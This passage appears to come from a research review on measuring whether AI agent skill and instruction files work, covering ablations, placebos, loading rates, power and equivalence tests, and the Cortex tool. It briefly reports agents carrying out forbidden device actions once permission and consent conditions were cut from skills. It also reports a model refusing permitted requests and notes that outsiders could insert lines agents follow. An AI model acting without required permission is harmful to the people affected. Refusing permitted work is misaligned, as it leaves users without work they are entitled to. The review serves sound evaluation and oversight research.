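The scoring is strict. An agent that breaks a required order fails every requirement attached to it. Suppose the release-notes skill has four requirements: list the changes, sort them, write a sentence for each, and add the footer code. An agent does all four but starts sorting before it has finished the list. If the order applies to both listing and sorting, the agent fails both and scores 50%, although it acted on every line. An agent that stops early also fails everything it didn't reach. The strict scoring may partly explain why the scores are so much lower than in Harness-IF, where even the weakest model followed about two-thirds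 of the rules that went against the default.

The score can also overstate a skill's effect. Dantanarayana and colleagues didn't run the models without the skills, so some of the 26% to 54% may come from default behavior, which accounted for much of the score in the study by Shaposhnikov and colleagues.

The study mainly tested SIGIL, a compiler that turns a skill into a program that runs the steps in order and calls the model where a step requires judgment. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, all four models scored 100%. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had no failures in 99 runs. Yet about 16% of the requirements existed only as instructions to the model, and a wrong judgment by the model was supposed to count as a failure. GPT-5 graded the runs with access to the program as well as the trace, and it may have credited the model with steps that the program only set up. If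 so, the gap between compiled and ordinary skills is smaller than measured.

### Labels for why a skill helped

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, asked a language model to judge how each skill had affected the work. They collected earlier runs of each task and turned them into both a skill and a set of cleaned-up records. They then compared three new runs of the task, one with the skill, one with the records and one with neither, making 528 such comparisons in total.

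The judge labeled 65.7% of the runs with a skill as procedural anchoring, meaning that the skill gave the agent a usable order of steps, a checklist or a verification plan. It found that the skill supplied knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5%. The remaining labels were for warnings about pitfalls, skills with no meaningful use, and skills that did harm. The percentages include failed runs. About 347 runs got the anchoring label, but only 327 runs with a skill succeeded, so at least 20 anchored runs failed.

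Jiang and colleagues conclude that skills mostly stabilize what an agent does and seldom work by supplying missing facts. That seems to conflict with SkillCenter and SkillsBench, where the largest gains came from skills containing details the model lacked. Part of the conflict may come from the labels, because the same line can be both procedure and knowledge.

In one example, the agent had to make an online shop's checkout respond in under 800 milliseconds while still calling the outside services it relied on. With neither skill nor records, the agent's version responded in 7 milliseconds and failed a test designed to catch code that skips those services. With the records, it took 915 milliseconds, and with the skill, it took about 712 and passed every test. The skill advised fetching independent data in parallel and starting each dependent request as soon as the data it needs arrives, and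 the agent's code did both. This advice is both an ordering of steps and a programming technique that the agent hadn't applied in the other two runs, but the judge had to choose a single label for each case.

The judge also received only the first 4,000 and last 8,000 characters of each trace and the first 3,000 characters of the skill, so it could miss a fact that the agent used in the middle of a long run. It was told which run had the skill and whether the run had passed, which makes it easy to credit the skill with any success.

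The judge's other labels show signs of error. It classified 55 of the 528 runs with neither skill nor records as successes guided by a skill. Some of these tasks come with their own skills, which might explain a few cases if the files were still there. But the 528 comparisons come from 88 tasks, and each task's run without a skill appears to have been reused in six comparisons. If so, the judge must have labeled at least one identical run in two different ways, since 55 isn't divisible by six. One person checked the categories the judge chose from, but not its 528 comparisons.

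### What the labels can't separate

A label describes what an agent appeared to do with a skill, but it doesn't measure what happens when the text changes, as a placebo test does. For example, an agent could load one of Zhang and colleagues' random rule files, run the tests before editing anything, and fix the bug. A judge could reasonably say that the file had anchored the agent's procedure. But the random files did as well as the curated ones in that study, and the agent might have run the tests first with no file at all. The anchoring label is therefore compatible with a content effect, a presence effect or neither.

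Jiang and colleagues also varied the text itself, which gives stronger evidence than their labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted 26 command-line tasks five times with each of the following:

| Text supplied | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Short plan based on the request | 47.7% |
| Template for testing first | 59.2% |
| Records of five successful runs | 62.3% |
| Skill based on five successful runs | 79.2% |
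| Skill based on five failed runs | 47.7% |

The short plan is the closest thing to a placebo, and it didn't help. It is an imperfect placebo because it concerns the task and the experimenters didn't match its length or format to the skill's. The last two rows are a better comparison. Both texts are skills for the same tasks, written by a model given the same instructions, yet their results differ by 31.5 points. The mere presence of a skill can't easily explain that difference, so the content of these skills evidently mattered a great deal. The gain is probably larger than an ordinary skill would give, since the writing model had seen five successful attempts at the task being tested.

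Even this comparison doesn't show whether the procedure or the knowledge was responsible, because a skill based on successful runs probably has better versions of both. Separating them would require two more versions of each skill, one that keeps the steps but removes any facts the model doesn't already know, and one that keeps the facts but lists them in no particular order. For the release notes, the first version would leave out the footer code, and the second the sequence of listing, sorting and writing.

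## Files that never load, random variation and sample size

An agent can't follow a procedure it never opens. If agents choose their own skills, the average result mixes runs in which the agent loaded the skill with runs in which it didn't, so a skill that works well can look almost useless.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks, with three attempts at each task in each of several conditions. In the most realistic condition, the agent searched 34,198 public skills, none written for these tasks, and shortlisted five. Claude Opus 4.6 opened at least one skill in only 16.3% of its runs. It passed 38.4% of runs, compared with 35.4% without skills.

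Suppose that opening a skill raises the pass rate by 20 points, and that an unopened skill does nothing. The average gain over all runs is then

0.163 × 20 + 0.837 × 0 ≈ 3.3 points

This is close to the 3.0 points that Claude gained, so skills may have had a large effect in the few runs that loaded one. They may also have had no effect, because a three-point difference on 84 tasks could easily be chance. The results for the other two models show no sign of a large hidden benefit. Kimi K2.5 opened skills in 37.7% of runs and Qwen3.5 in 54.8%, and both did slightly worse than with no skills.

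How often an agent loads a skill file depends on the model and the task. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened none in the same program with the same skills. In *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini running in Codex read a skill file on at least 99% of questions about financial documents but on no more than 1% of spreadsheet tasks.

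Agents may load skills less often when many irrelevant ones are also installed. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, kept the right skills installed for each SkillsBench task and added 1,000 irrelevant ones. The share of runs in which the agent opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. The models could still recognize the right skills, picking out 73.9% of them when asked only to choose from the list. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%, a much smaller change than the drop in loading. A skill that passes an ablation with ten skills installed may therefore have little effect with a thousand installed, even if its text hasn't changed.

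### Telling the agent to load a skill

An experimenter can avoid dilution by putting the skill in the prompt or telling the agent to open it. Liu, Ji and colleagues used the skills that SkillsBench provides for each task to compare this approach with letting the agent decide whether to open them.

| Model | Pass rate, no skills | Pass rate, agent decides | Pass rate, told to load all | Runs that opened a skill when the agent decided |
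|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 51.2% | 55.4% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.5% | 31.6% | 41.2% | 73.8% |

The instruction to load everything added 9.6 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Claude, though Claude's gain could be due to chance. It added nothing for Kimi, which already opened skills in most runs.

Multiplying the gain from forced loading by the loading rate doesn't accurately predict the gain when a model chooses whether to load skills. For Claude, 62.2% of the 20.0-point forced gain is 12.4 points, but the voluntary gain was 15.8. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 15.3 points, but the voluntary gain was 11.1. Claude may tend to open skills where they help while Qwen doesn't, or these gaps may be noise. Opening one skill is also different from opening all of them, which Claude did in only 49% of its voluntary runs.

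An experiment can test a skill's text by forcing the agent to load it, but measuring what a user gets from installing the skill requires letting the agent decide whether to load it. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) built files describing how well-known researchers think. When such a file was available as a skill, an agent opened it in only 5 of 16 runs. Kassis ran the main experiments with an instruction file instead.

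### Sorting runs by whether they loaded a skill

If the agent decides when to load a skill, using the traces to compare runs that loaded one with runs that didn't can be misleading, because the agent chose which runs went into each group. Skills will seem to help if the agent looks for them mainly on easy tasks, and will seem to do harm if it looks for them mainly when it is stuck.

Cho and Park found cases where this comparison has the wrong sign. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite attempted 80 short Python tasks with a skill search tool, and the search returned skills on 64 of them. Its accuracy was 6.2 points higher on those 64 tasks than on the other 16, which looks like a benefit. But Cho and Park had also run the same tasks without the tool. On the 64 tasks, the model passed 2 that it had failed without skills and failed 12 that it had passed:

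(2 − 12) ÷ 64 = −15.6 points

They attribute this to models often retrieving skills on tasks that were easier to begin with. The error can also go the other way. On another set of coding tasks, Qwen3-235B scored 7.0 points lower on the tasks where it retrieved skills than on the others, but 15.5 points higher than it scored on those same tasks without skills. Across four sets of coding tasks, the two methods gave opposite signs in 17 of 52 comparisons. Some of those differences are close to zero, so their signs mean little, but the differences in the examples above are too large to dismiss for that reason.

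### What pairing doesn't remove

Running the same tasks with and without skills controls for task difficulty, but not for differences between runs of the same task. An agent may open a skill in one run and not in the next, and whether it does may depend on how the run is going.

Zhang sets this out in the review of skill evaluations. For a task x, let Y₁ be the result of a run with skills available and Y₀ the result of a run without them, where 1 is a pass and 0 a failure. Let μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) be the averages of these results over many runs, and let R = 1 if the agent loaded a skill in the run where it could. The paired comparison keeps only the cases with R = 1, and it splits into three parts:

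E[Y₁ − Y₀ | R = 1] = E[μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) | R = 1] + E[Y₁ − μ₁(x) | R = 1] − E[Y₀ − μ₀(x) | R = 1]

Here E[… | R = 1] is the average over the cases in which the agent loaded a skill. The parts on the right are:

- the real effect of having skills available, on the tasks where the agent tends to load them
- the luck in the run with skills, which is positive if the agent tends to load a skill when a run is going unusually well
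- the luck in the run without skills, which averages zero if the two runs are independent.

Zhang illustrates the problem with a coin toss, which can also be put in counts. Suppose there are 100 equally hard tasks, and half of all runs pass with or without the skill. The agent opens the skill only for a final check, once everything else works, so it opens it in exactly the 50 runs that pass. Independent runs of the same 50 tasks without the skill will pass only about 25 times. The paired comparison therefore shows a gain of 50 points for a useless skill, which is 0 + 0.5 − 0 in the formula. If the agent instead opened the skill only in runs that were going to fail, the comparison would show a loss of 50 points.

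The bias disappears in this example if both runs share the same luck and always pass or fail together, since the sum becomes 0 + 0.5 − 0.5. Cho and Park used the same random seed for both runs of a task, but only one of the prompts described the search tool, so it isn't clear how much luck the runs shared. Cho and Park say that their measure isn't an unbiased causal effect. Zhang considers it a useful diagnostic for one setup.

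Even without bias from luck, the comparison measures the effect of having skills available, not of loading one. Cho and Park ran a control in which the search tool was present but never returned a skill. Over all tasks, Gemini's accuracy still fell by 15.4 points, compared with 17.9 with the normal skills. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell by 10.0 points in the control and 15.8 with the normal skills. This comparison is rough because the control repeated one set of 80 tasks while the normal condition covered three sets, but it suggests that much of the loss in accuracy came from offering the tool and not from the text of any skill.

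Skill descriptions can have a similar effect. In one of Tank and Nama's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to calculate an average customs-duty rate. It answered correctly without skills. With each of three skill libraries, it gave the same wrong figure, although it never opened a skill. Tank and Nama trace the error to the words "revised" and "customs" in two descriptions. Three identical wrong answers are unlikely to be due to chance, but the correct answer comes from a single run.

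To isolate the effect of loading a skill, an experimenter has to control whether the agent loads it. The experimenter could pause the agent when it is about to open a skill, make two copies of the run at that point, and let only one copy load the text. Tank and Nama recommend a simpler design with three conditions: no skills, skill descriptions only, and descriptions plus access to the full skills. The last two conditions differ only in whether the agent can open the full text of a skill.

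### Tasks gained and tasks lost

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time even if nothing has changed. On Tank and Nama's 392 spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4-mini almost never read a skill file, yet between 51 and 57 tasks changed outcome with each skill library. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, with net gains of three to seven tasks. Tank and Nama attribute some of the changed outcomes to the skill descriptions, but they ran each condition only once, so ordinary variation might explain most of them.

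The average gain from a skill can be nearly the same in two evaluations even when different tasks improve in each. *VISE* (2026) reports two evaluations of a method that improves skills automatically, both on the same 81 tasks. The average gain was 25.6 points in one and 25.0 in the other, but of the 36 tasks that improved in at least one evaluation, only 17 improved in both. A single pair of runs per task is therefore an unreliable way to identify which tasks a skill helps.

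McNemar's test is the usual way to judge whether gains outnumber losses by more than chance would produce. It applies when each task has one pass or failure per condition, and it uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. In the rule-file experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the agent gained 12 of 58 tasks with randomly chosen rules and lost 4. If the rules made no difference, each of these 16 changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The probability of 12 or more gains is then

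(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.038

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 or 16 gains, and 65,536 is 2¹⁶, the number of possible sequences. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives p = 0.077. With one loss fewer, p would have been 0.035, so the result's significance at the usual 0.05 threshold depends on a single task. For Gemini's 2 gains and 12 losses, the same test gives p = 0.013.

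Very small experiments can't reach the threshold. Five gains and no losses give p = 0.063, while six gains and no losses give p = 0.031. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that a comparison on 60 tasks therefore needs an observed difference of at least six tasks, or ten points. It calculates that such a comparison would detect a true improvement of five points only about 8% of the time.

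A significant result means that the pass rates probably differ, but it doesn't identify which tasks the skill harmed. Zhang gives an example in which a skill has no effect and each run has a 50% chance of passing. With three runs per condition, 34% of tasks will do worse with the skill purely by chance. Testing more tasks would only measure that percentage more precisely, not reduce it. Similarly, Tank and Nama report 553 gains and 324 losses over 18 comparisons. Some of those losses are surely real, but the totals don't show how many.

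If the agent attempts each task several times, the experimenter should average the runs for each task before running statistical tests, because repeated attempts at one task provide very little information about other tasks. Xu and Wu did this in their study of how skills present information, treating their 1,800 runs as results for 30 tasks.

### How many tasks an experiment needs

The power of an experiment is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. For one run per task in each condition, the number of tasks needed for 80% power is approximately

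n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × c ÷ d² ≈ 7.85 × c ÷ d²

where c is the share of tasks that change outcome in either direction, and d is the true difference in pass rate. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the comparison with random rules, 16 of 58 tasks changed outcome, or about 28%, and the observed difference was about 14 points. Detecting a true effect of that size would take

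7.85 × 0.28 ÷ 0.14² ≈ 112 tasks

and detecting one of five points would take about 880. A slightly more exact formula, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) credits to Connor (1987), gives 110 and 877. The table shows how the approximate number depends on c and d.

| True difference | 15% of tasks change | 28% change | 40% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,310 | 2,440 | 3,490 |
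| 5 points | 470 | 880 | 1,260 |
| 10 points | 120 | 220 | 310 |
| 14 points | 60 | 110 | 160 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of tasks an experiment needs, so a skill that the agent rarely loads takes many more tasks to test. If 28% of tasks change outcome and a skill adds 20 points whenever it loads, the experiment needs about 55 tasks when the agent always loads the skill. If the agent loads it in 16.3% of runs, the average effect shrinks to 3.3 points, and the experiment needs more than 2,000 tasks.

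The share of tasks whose results change matters because gains and losses that cancel out are noise. Averaging several runs of each task reduces this noise, so repeats can be worthwhile when suitable tasks are scarce. For example, Wang and colleagues would have needed 30 random subsets of their skill store instead of 12 for an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point effect of one skill on one task.

The formula can also be turned around to find the smallest effect that an experiment could reliably detect, as in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026):

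d ≈ 2.8 × √(c ÷ n)

With 58 tasks, of which 28% change outcome, the experiment would find a 19-percentage-point effect significant about 80% of the time. It might still find a smaller effect significant, but would miss it more than 20% of the time.

### No significant difference is not equivalence

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tests each skill on ten programming requirements and labels it "Ineffective" if the average difference isn't significant. The paper explains that the label means no effect was detected, not that the effect is zero. But someone who sees only the label could easily delete a useful skill.

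*Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) handles a similar result more carefully. The experimenters changed one feature at a time in a system that uses a skill to answer customer-support questions. No version differed significantly from the original on 132 cases, so they report the direction of each difference and make no causal claim. Between 19 and 23 cases changed outcome in each comparison. By the formula above, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about nine or ten percentage points or more.

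Showing that two versions are practically the same requires an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The steps are:

1. Before the experiment, choose the smallest difference that would matter, for example five points. This is the margin.
2. Start from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large, in one direction or the other.
3. Run the experiment and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference.
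4. Reject the assumption, and call the versions equivalent within five points, only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5.

The procedure uses a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because it combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate (*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, 2026).

The random and curated rule files both led to 37 passes on 58 tasks, so the observed difference is zero. But if 28% of tasks changed outcome between the two files, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −11 to +11 points. This would show equivalence within 15 points but not within five. An experiment would need about 960 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five points when there is truly no difference.

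The data-science skills come closer to this standard. Their content effect was +0.6 points, with a 90% interval of roughly −1.8 to +3.0. This interval would establish equivalence within five points, though not within two, if the experimenters had chosen the margin in advance. A margin chosen after seeing the data can rule out large effects, but it can't establish that the remaining ones are too small to matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) makes the same distinction for its own results.

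A finding of equivalence also applies only to the tasks tested. Kassis measured how many of the problems planted in four engineering tasks an agent found with an expert's profile loaded, and ruled out a difference of ten points from each alternative. But the agent found 95% to 97% of the problems with no profile, so no file could have added more than five points. The result rules out a large loss but doesn't show whether the profiles would help with harder work.

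### What an ablation report should state

The table lists the minimum, with invented entries for the release-notes skill.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| The arms: what the agent could load in each, who decided whether to load it, and whether arms share a baseline | Real skill, placebo skill of equal length, no skill; the agent decided; both skills share one set of runs without a skill |
| Loading rate in each arm | Real skill opened in 102 of 120 runs, placebo in 99 of 120 |
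| Repeats | 120 tasks, one run per arm, and a second run without a skill to measure ordinary variation |
| Default behavior | Without a skill, 70% of the notes had the three headings and none had a footer code |
| Smallest effect it could reliably detect | About 14 points in the pass rate, with 28% of tasks changing outcome |

Readers also need both the number of tasks gained and the number lost, because they can't calculate McNemar's test from the difference alone. Comparing every skill with the same baseline runs saves money, but if those runs score low by chance, every skill looks better than it is, as probably happened with the seven rule files.

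The loading rate also has to be measured over repeated runs. In *Skill Roulette*, a plan for a study of 20,400 runs, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) require an agent to open a clearly relevant skill in 60 out of 60 runs before they use that skill in their main experiments. An agent with a true loading rate of 95% would do this only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰), so a perfect score is good evidence that the rate is above 95%. Ten openings in ten runs would be much weaker evidence, because an agent that opens the skill only 75% of the time would still produce that result in about one out of every 18 sets of ten runs.

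## What a reader can infer from a skill store

If an agent's know-how is in text files, people can read what it has learned, correct the mistakes and delete what they don't want. Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, writes that "Forgetting is trivial: just delete the tokens." Developers can also compare two versions of the memory or go back to an older one.

Supporters of this idea usually compare it with learning that changes a model's weights. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, people can delete a harmful document that an agent retrieves, whereas continual learning changes the model itself. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes the fullest safety argument. If agents store what they learn as text, a filter can check what they kept, and people can remove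 those memories when an agent drifts too far from the model its developer tested. The same post concedes that files are easy to copy, so an agent could pass on bad lessons more easily than it could copy its weights.

Other researchers want ordinary users and organizations to have these powers. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that users should be able to correct or delete an agent's wrong inferences about them without searching through menus. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat skills in *SoK* as units that an organization can govern, each with a recorded origin, a level of trust, and a process for revising and retiring it.

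Reading, editing and deleting each depend on a different link between the text and the agent's behavior, so evidence for one link doesn't necessarily support the others.

### Reading, editing and deleting

Reading a skill store helps with oversight if it lets someone predict what the agent will do. The best test is to reverse the instructions and see whether the behavior reverses, as it did when Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues replaced a good coding standard with a bad one. Showing that a skill outperforms a placebo text isn't quite enough, because a skill can change an agent's work in ways nobody would guess from its wording.

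The agent also has to load a skill's text to use it. In one of Giampieri's tests, two human-written skills covered updating the project's changelog and getting the current time from the project's own clock module. A reader of the store would have expected the agent to do both. The agent opened neither skill in 90 runs, and it passed none of the tasks that required a changelog update.

Some tools try to work out after a run which text mattered. *MemoSync* (2026) describes one that labels each memory a coding agent has loaded as violated, as having shaped the work, as not applicable, or as having no visible effect. A violation may be plain from the trace, but one run can't show that a memory shaped the work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found little research on tracing actions back to stored text. The records needed for such tracing often don't exist. If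 the program doesn't record what it loaded, a reviewer can read only the current version of the text, which may differ from what the agent had when it acted.

Predicting how an edit to a skill will change an agent's behavior requires the same kind of evidence as predicting behavior from reading the skill, but the evidence must cover the edited line. If someone corrects the footer code in the release-notes skill, a test showing that the skill improves the notes doesn't establish that the agent will use the new code. An edit can also work only some of the time, as the audit comment did in McMillan's study.

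Deletion is the most demanding of the three because the behavior has to disappear with the text, and it won't if the model acts that way by default. In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment, deleting the bad standard left two-thirds of the decisions wrong, while replacing it with a good one fixed them all. Behavior can also persist because a duplicate line remains or because the agent copies earlier work.

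Supporters of written memory are right that, as long as the weights don't change, emptying the store returns the agent to the model that its developer released. This can undo what the agent has learned since its release, but it leaves the model's original behavior in place. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) says that people can edit a memory if the program exposes it, but that changing a pattern in the weights takes new data or a new release of the model.

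### What each pattern of results supports

| Pattern of results | A reader may conclude | A reader may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the text lowers the pass rate, but placebo text works as well | Having some text there helps on these tasks | The agent acts on these particular instructions |
| Neither removing nor replacing the text changes anything | The text makes no detectable difference to this measure on these tasks | The agent ignores the text, or would ignore a different line in its place |
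| The agent follows a change to a single line | The agent uses that line | The agent uses the lines around it, or would stop the behavior if the line were gone |
| Repeatable gains on some tasks cancel losses on others | The text affects what the agent does | The text is useless or safe to delete |
| The behavior continues after deletion | Something else is enough to produce it, such as the model's default or a duplicate line | The agent ignored the line while it was there |

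Many readers will have only a removal test to go on, and it can't distinguish the first row from a real content effect.

### Harmless text and harmful behavior

An agent can still be unsafe when a reviewer has read its whole skill store and found nothing objectionable. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) show this in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*. Using four models in a simulated environment, they compared 12 skills for operating equipment such as door locks, cameras and heaters with shortened versions of the same skills. Of the 48 shortened versions, 31 had no instructions left.

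A skill whose text contains nothing objectionable can still be unsafe because of what it leaves out. Some requests lacked a necessary permission or failed another condition, such as the residents' consent to a camera. Agents carried out the forbidden action in 38 of 432 such cases with the original skills and in 265 with the shortened ones. The models often did what the user asked by default, and the missing instructions had prevented this.

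Reviewers need to look for missing protections as well as bad lines, and to test the agent itself. Even harmless additions can have side effects. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe in risky situations. Agents may also follow lines that an outsider has inserted, so a review is valid only until someone changes the store.

### An average effect of zero

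The opposite error is to find no average effect and conclude that a line does nothing. Suppose someone adds "Leave out changes that users can't see" to the release-notes skill and tests it on four projects. These are invented counts:

| Project | Passed without the line | Passed with the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +2/3 |
| Website | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +1/3 |
| Programming library | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | −1 |
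| Game | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 |

The changes add up to zero, yet the agent now fails the library task every time, perhaps because programmers who use a library need to know about internal changes. Giampieri's tool, Cortex, also calculates the sum of the gains and the largest drop on any one task. Here both equal 1, so the problem would be visible. Three runs per project is very few, so the next step would be to repeat the library task. If the drop is real, restricting the line to apps and websites would make more sense than deleting it.

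The average effect can also be zero because the text never reached the agent. Giampieri repeated the Cortex experiment four times from scratch, and each time the tool wrote rules about handling money. In one repetition, the rules covered only five named files. They loaded in none of the 30 attempts at new money tasks, and the pass rate was 26.7% with or without them. In the other three, the rules covered the whole billing folder and loaded almost every time, and the pass rate rose from about 25% to between 90% and 100%.

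### Rules for rare cases

A rule with no effect on a benchmark can often still matter in the rare case it was written for. If that case comes up in one task out of 500, a benchmark of 58 tasks has only about an 11% chance of including it.

Zhan and colleagues built their experiment around this problem. A program shortened the skills by deleting one clause at a time, keeping each deletion if the agent still did about as well, within ten percentage points, on a set of ordinary tasks. The user had every necessary permission in all of these tasks. The program removed between 94.5% and 97.9% of the clauses, depending on the model. A team that saw only those results would have had reason to accept the shorter files.

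The ordinary tasks could not have revealed the danger, however many were run, because they all met the conditions for acting. An agent that ignored a condition could therefore produce the same results as one that checked it. Zhan and colleagues wrote matched requests that kept the action and its settings the same but changed one fact, such as whether a resident had consented. Each model faced 108 requests that it should have refused, and the table shows how many forbidden actions went ahead.

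| Model | Original skills | Shortened skills | Shortened skills with the conditions restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 43 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 | 108 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 2 | 56 | 1 |

The last column is good evidence that the agents used the conditions, even though removing them had made no difference on ordinary tasks. Written conditions alone weren't enough for Gemma, but when a separate program checked the conditions before each action, no forbidden action went ahead with any model. With that check in place, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 27 of 36 permitted requests, compared with 34 with the original skills. It refused the other nine before the check ran.

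The objection about rare cases is a reason to test a rule on those cases. If it exempted rules from testing, it would justify keeping every line forever. Someone who wants to keep a consent rule can run two requests that differ only in whether consent was given. If nobody can describe a situation in which a rule would change the right action, the case for keeping it is weak. Passing such a test is limited evidence, because agents might respond differently to other wordings of the same request. Zhan and colleagues used one wording per request.

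### How Cortex tests a store

Cortex uses ablations to decide what goes into a store and what comes out. It works with skills and with rules, which in Claude Code can be notes that load automatically when the agent reads certain files. During normal work, Cortex records the developer's corrections and saves repaired problems as tasks with automatic checks. If the same correction comes up at least three times, or one cause explains two or more failing tasks, a model writes a new skill or rule to address it. Testing has three steps:

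1. The agent attempts the relevant failing tasks twice with the current store and twice with the new text added. Cortex rejects text that never loads or brings no gain.
2. If the text survives, the agent attempts every saved task three times in each condition.
3. A script looks only at tasks where the text reached the context. It keeps the text if the agent wins at least two more runs overall and no task gets noticeably worse. A task that always passed before may not lose even one run, though Cortex repeats the test before rejecting text for that reason alone.

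Cortex tests old text by removing it and making the same comparison in reverse. It permanently deletes the text only if the text loaded at least once and removing it did no measurable harm. Text that never loaded stays, labeled "unmeasured", because a skill for something that happens twice a year would look useless the rest of the time.

Giampieri evaluated Cortex with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a small project whose conventions the model often broke. On 23 new tasks involving those conventions, the pass rate rose from 21.5% without skills or rules to 76.5% with the skills and rules Cortex had kept, a gain of 55 points (95% confidence interval 34 to 74). On ordinary bugs, where there was no convention to learn, the pass rate hardly changed. In one store, Giampieri replaced the body of a skill with neutral filler. The agent still opened the skill in 16 of 18 runs, but its pass rate on the relevant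 tasks was 11%, compared with 70% with the real text.

The tests of Cortex's judgment are less convincing. Cortex kept none of the 20 useless and 5 harmful texts that Giampieri submitted, but the agent never opened the useless ones or two of the harmful ones. The other three harmful texts loaded mostly on tasks that the agent was already failing, where they couldn't make the result worse. Cortex kept only two of four texts that Giampieri knew to be good, because the agent never opened the other two.

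The deletion test gave the expected answer for six of eight items. It kept all four texts that Cortex had learned, each of which cost the agent at least nine runs when removed. But it also kept a useless skill that the agent hadn't opened in any of 18 runs, because two tasks did worse without it, presumably by chance. Such mistakes should be common. If six tasks each pass 95% of the time regardless of a skill, the probability that at least one passes all three runs with the skill and loses a run without it is

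1 − [1 − 0.95³ × (1 − 0.95³)]⁶ ≈ 0.54

Cortex would keep a useless skill more than half the time in this situation. That may be a sensible precaution, but it means that text which survived the test may have no effect.

Reading the texts didn't predict the test results well either. Cortex has an optional feature in which another model estimates how relevant a new text is to the tasks where it would load. Giampieri switched it off during the study and compared its estimates with the results afterwards. One text that Cortex kept scored 17% for relevance, while one that it rejected for making tasks worse scored 75%. Skipping every text that scored below 35%, the feature's warning level, would have avoided testing three texts that Cortex later discarded, but it would also have lost six that Cortex kept.

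Changing the model can make much of a skill store unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 5 already passed 88.9% of the convention tasks without any skills or rules. One of the stores built for Haiku raised that pass rate by only 5.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The deletion test marked two of that store's four texts as removable. The money rule was clearly removable, since Sonnet passed every new money task without it. The other text, a checklist, came with an 11-point gain on new tasks, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the gain was real.

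All the positive results come from one project designed to give Cortex something to learn. On a real open-source project, the agent passed the automatic checks on the first attempt in seven of eight sessions, so Cortex learned nothing. Testing new texts cost between $33 and $129 per repetition, even with a small model and small tasks.

### Why instruction files keep growing

Most developers don't run such tests, and their files get longer. *Audit your Agent files* (Osmani, 2026) describes how people add a rule each time the agent makes a mistake, then hesitate to delete old rules in case the results get much worse. Osmani reviews these files every few weeks and keeps only the instructions that are still justified.

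*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracks 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in the average file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. People seldom removed instructions one at a time. About two-thirds of all removals came from rewrites that cut at least 75% of a file, and the files then started growing again.

The chance that someone would delete an instruction halved with about every three commits (saved sets of changes) it survived. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a line and then don't dare remove it. The evidence is correlational, so old lines might instead survive because they are better. Chakrabarti tested a related explanation, that fragile instructions are deleted early, and it fit the data worse.

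When no one remembers why an instruction was added, it is hard to find out by testing whether it is still needed. If two instructions are duplicates, removing either one alone may change nothing, even though removing both would. A complete check would therefore have to cover every combination of instructions, and the median file had 39, which gives 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations. With a note such as "added because release notes went out without the footer code", a later editor would know which behavior to check.

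To see whether such notes help, Chakrabarti had one model maintain instructions for another. The maintaining model didn't know the exact requirements and was told only what kind of failure had occurred. In one condition, it could explain why it had added each instruction in comments that the working model never saw. After 51 rounds, the instructions maintained without comments were 211% longer than a reference set, while those maintained with comments were only 1.4% longer. Both versions met 44% of the requirements, compared with about 86% for the reference set, so the comments kept the file short but didn't help it meet more requirements.

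A shorter version of the experiment included a placebo, in which the maintaining model read comments from unrelated tasks. The model cut the instructions at least as much as it did with real comments, but the share of requirements met was 5.1 points lower. Apparently, comments of any kind encouraged the model to delete lines, and the content of the real ones helped it choose the right lines.

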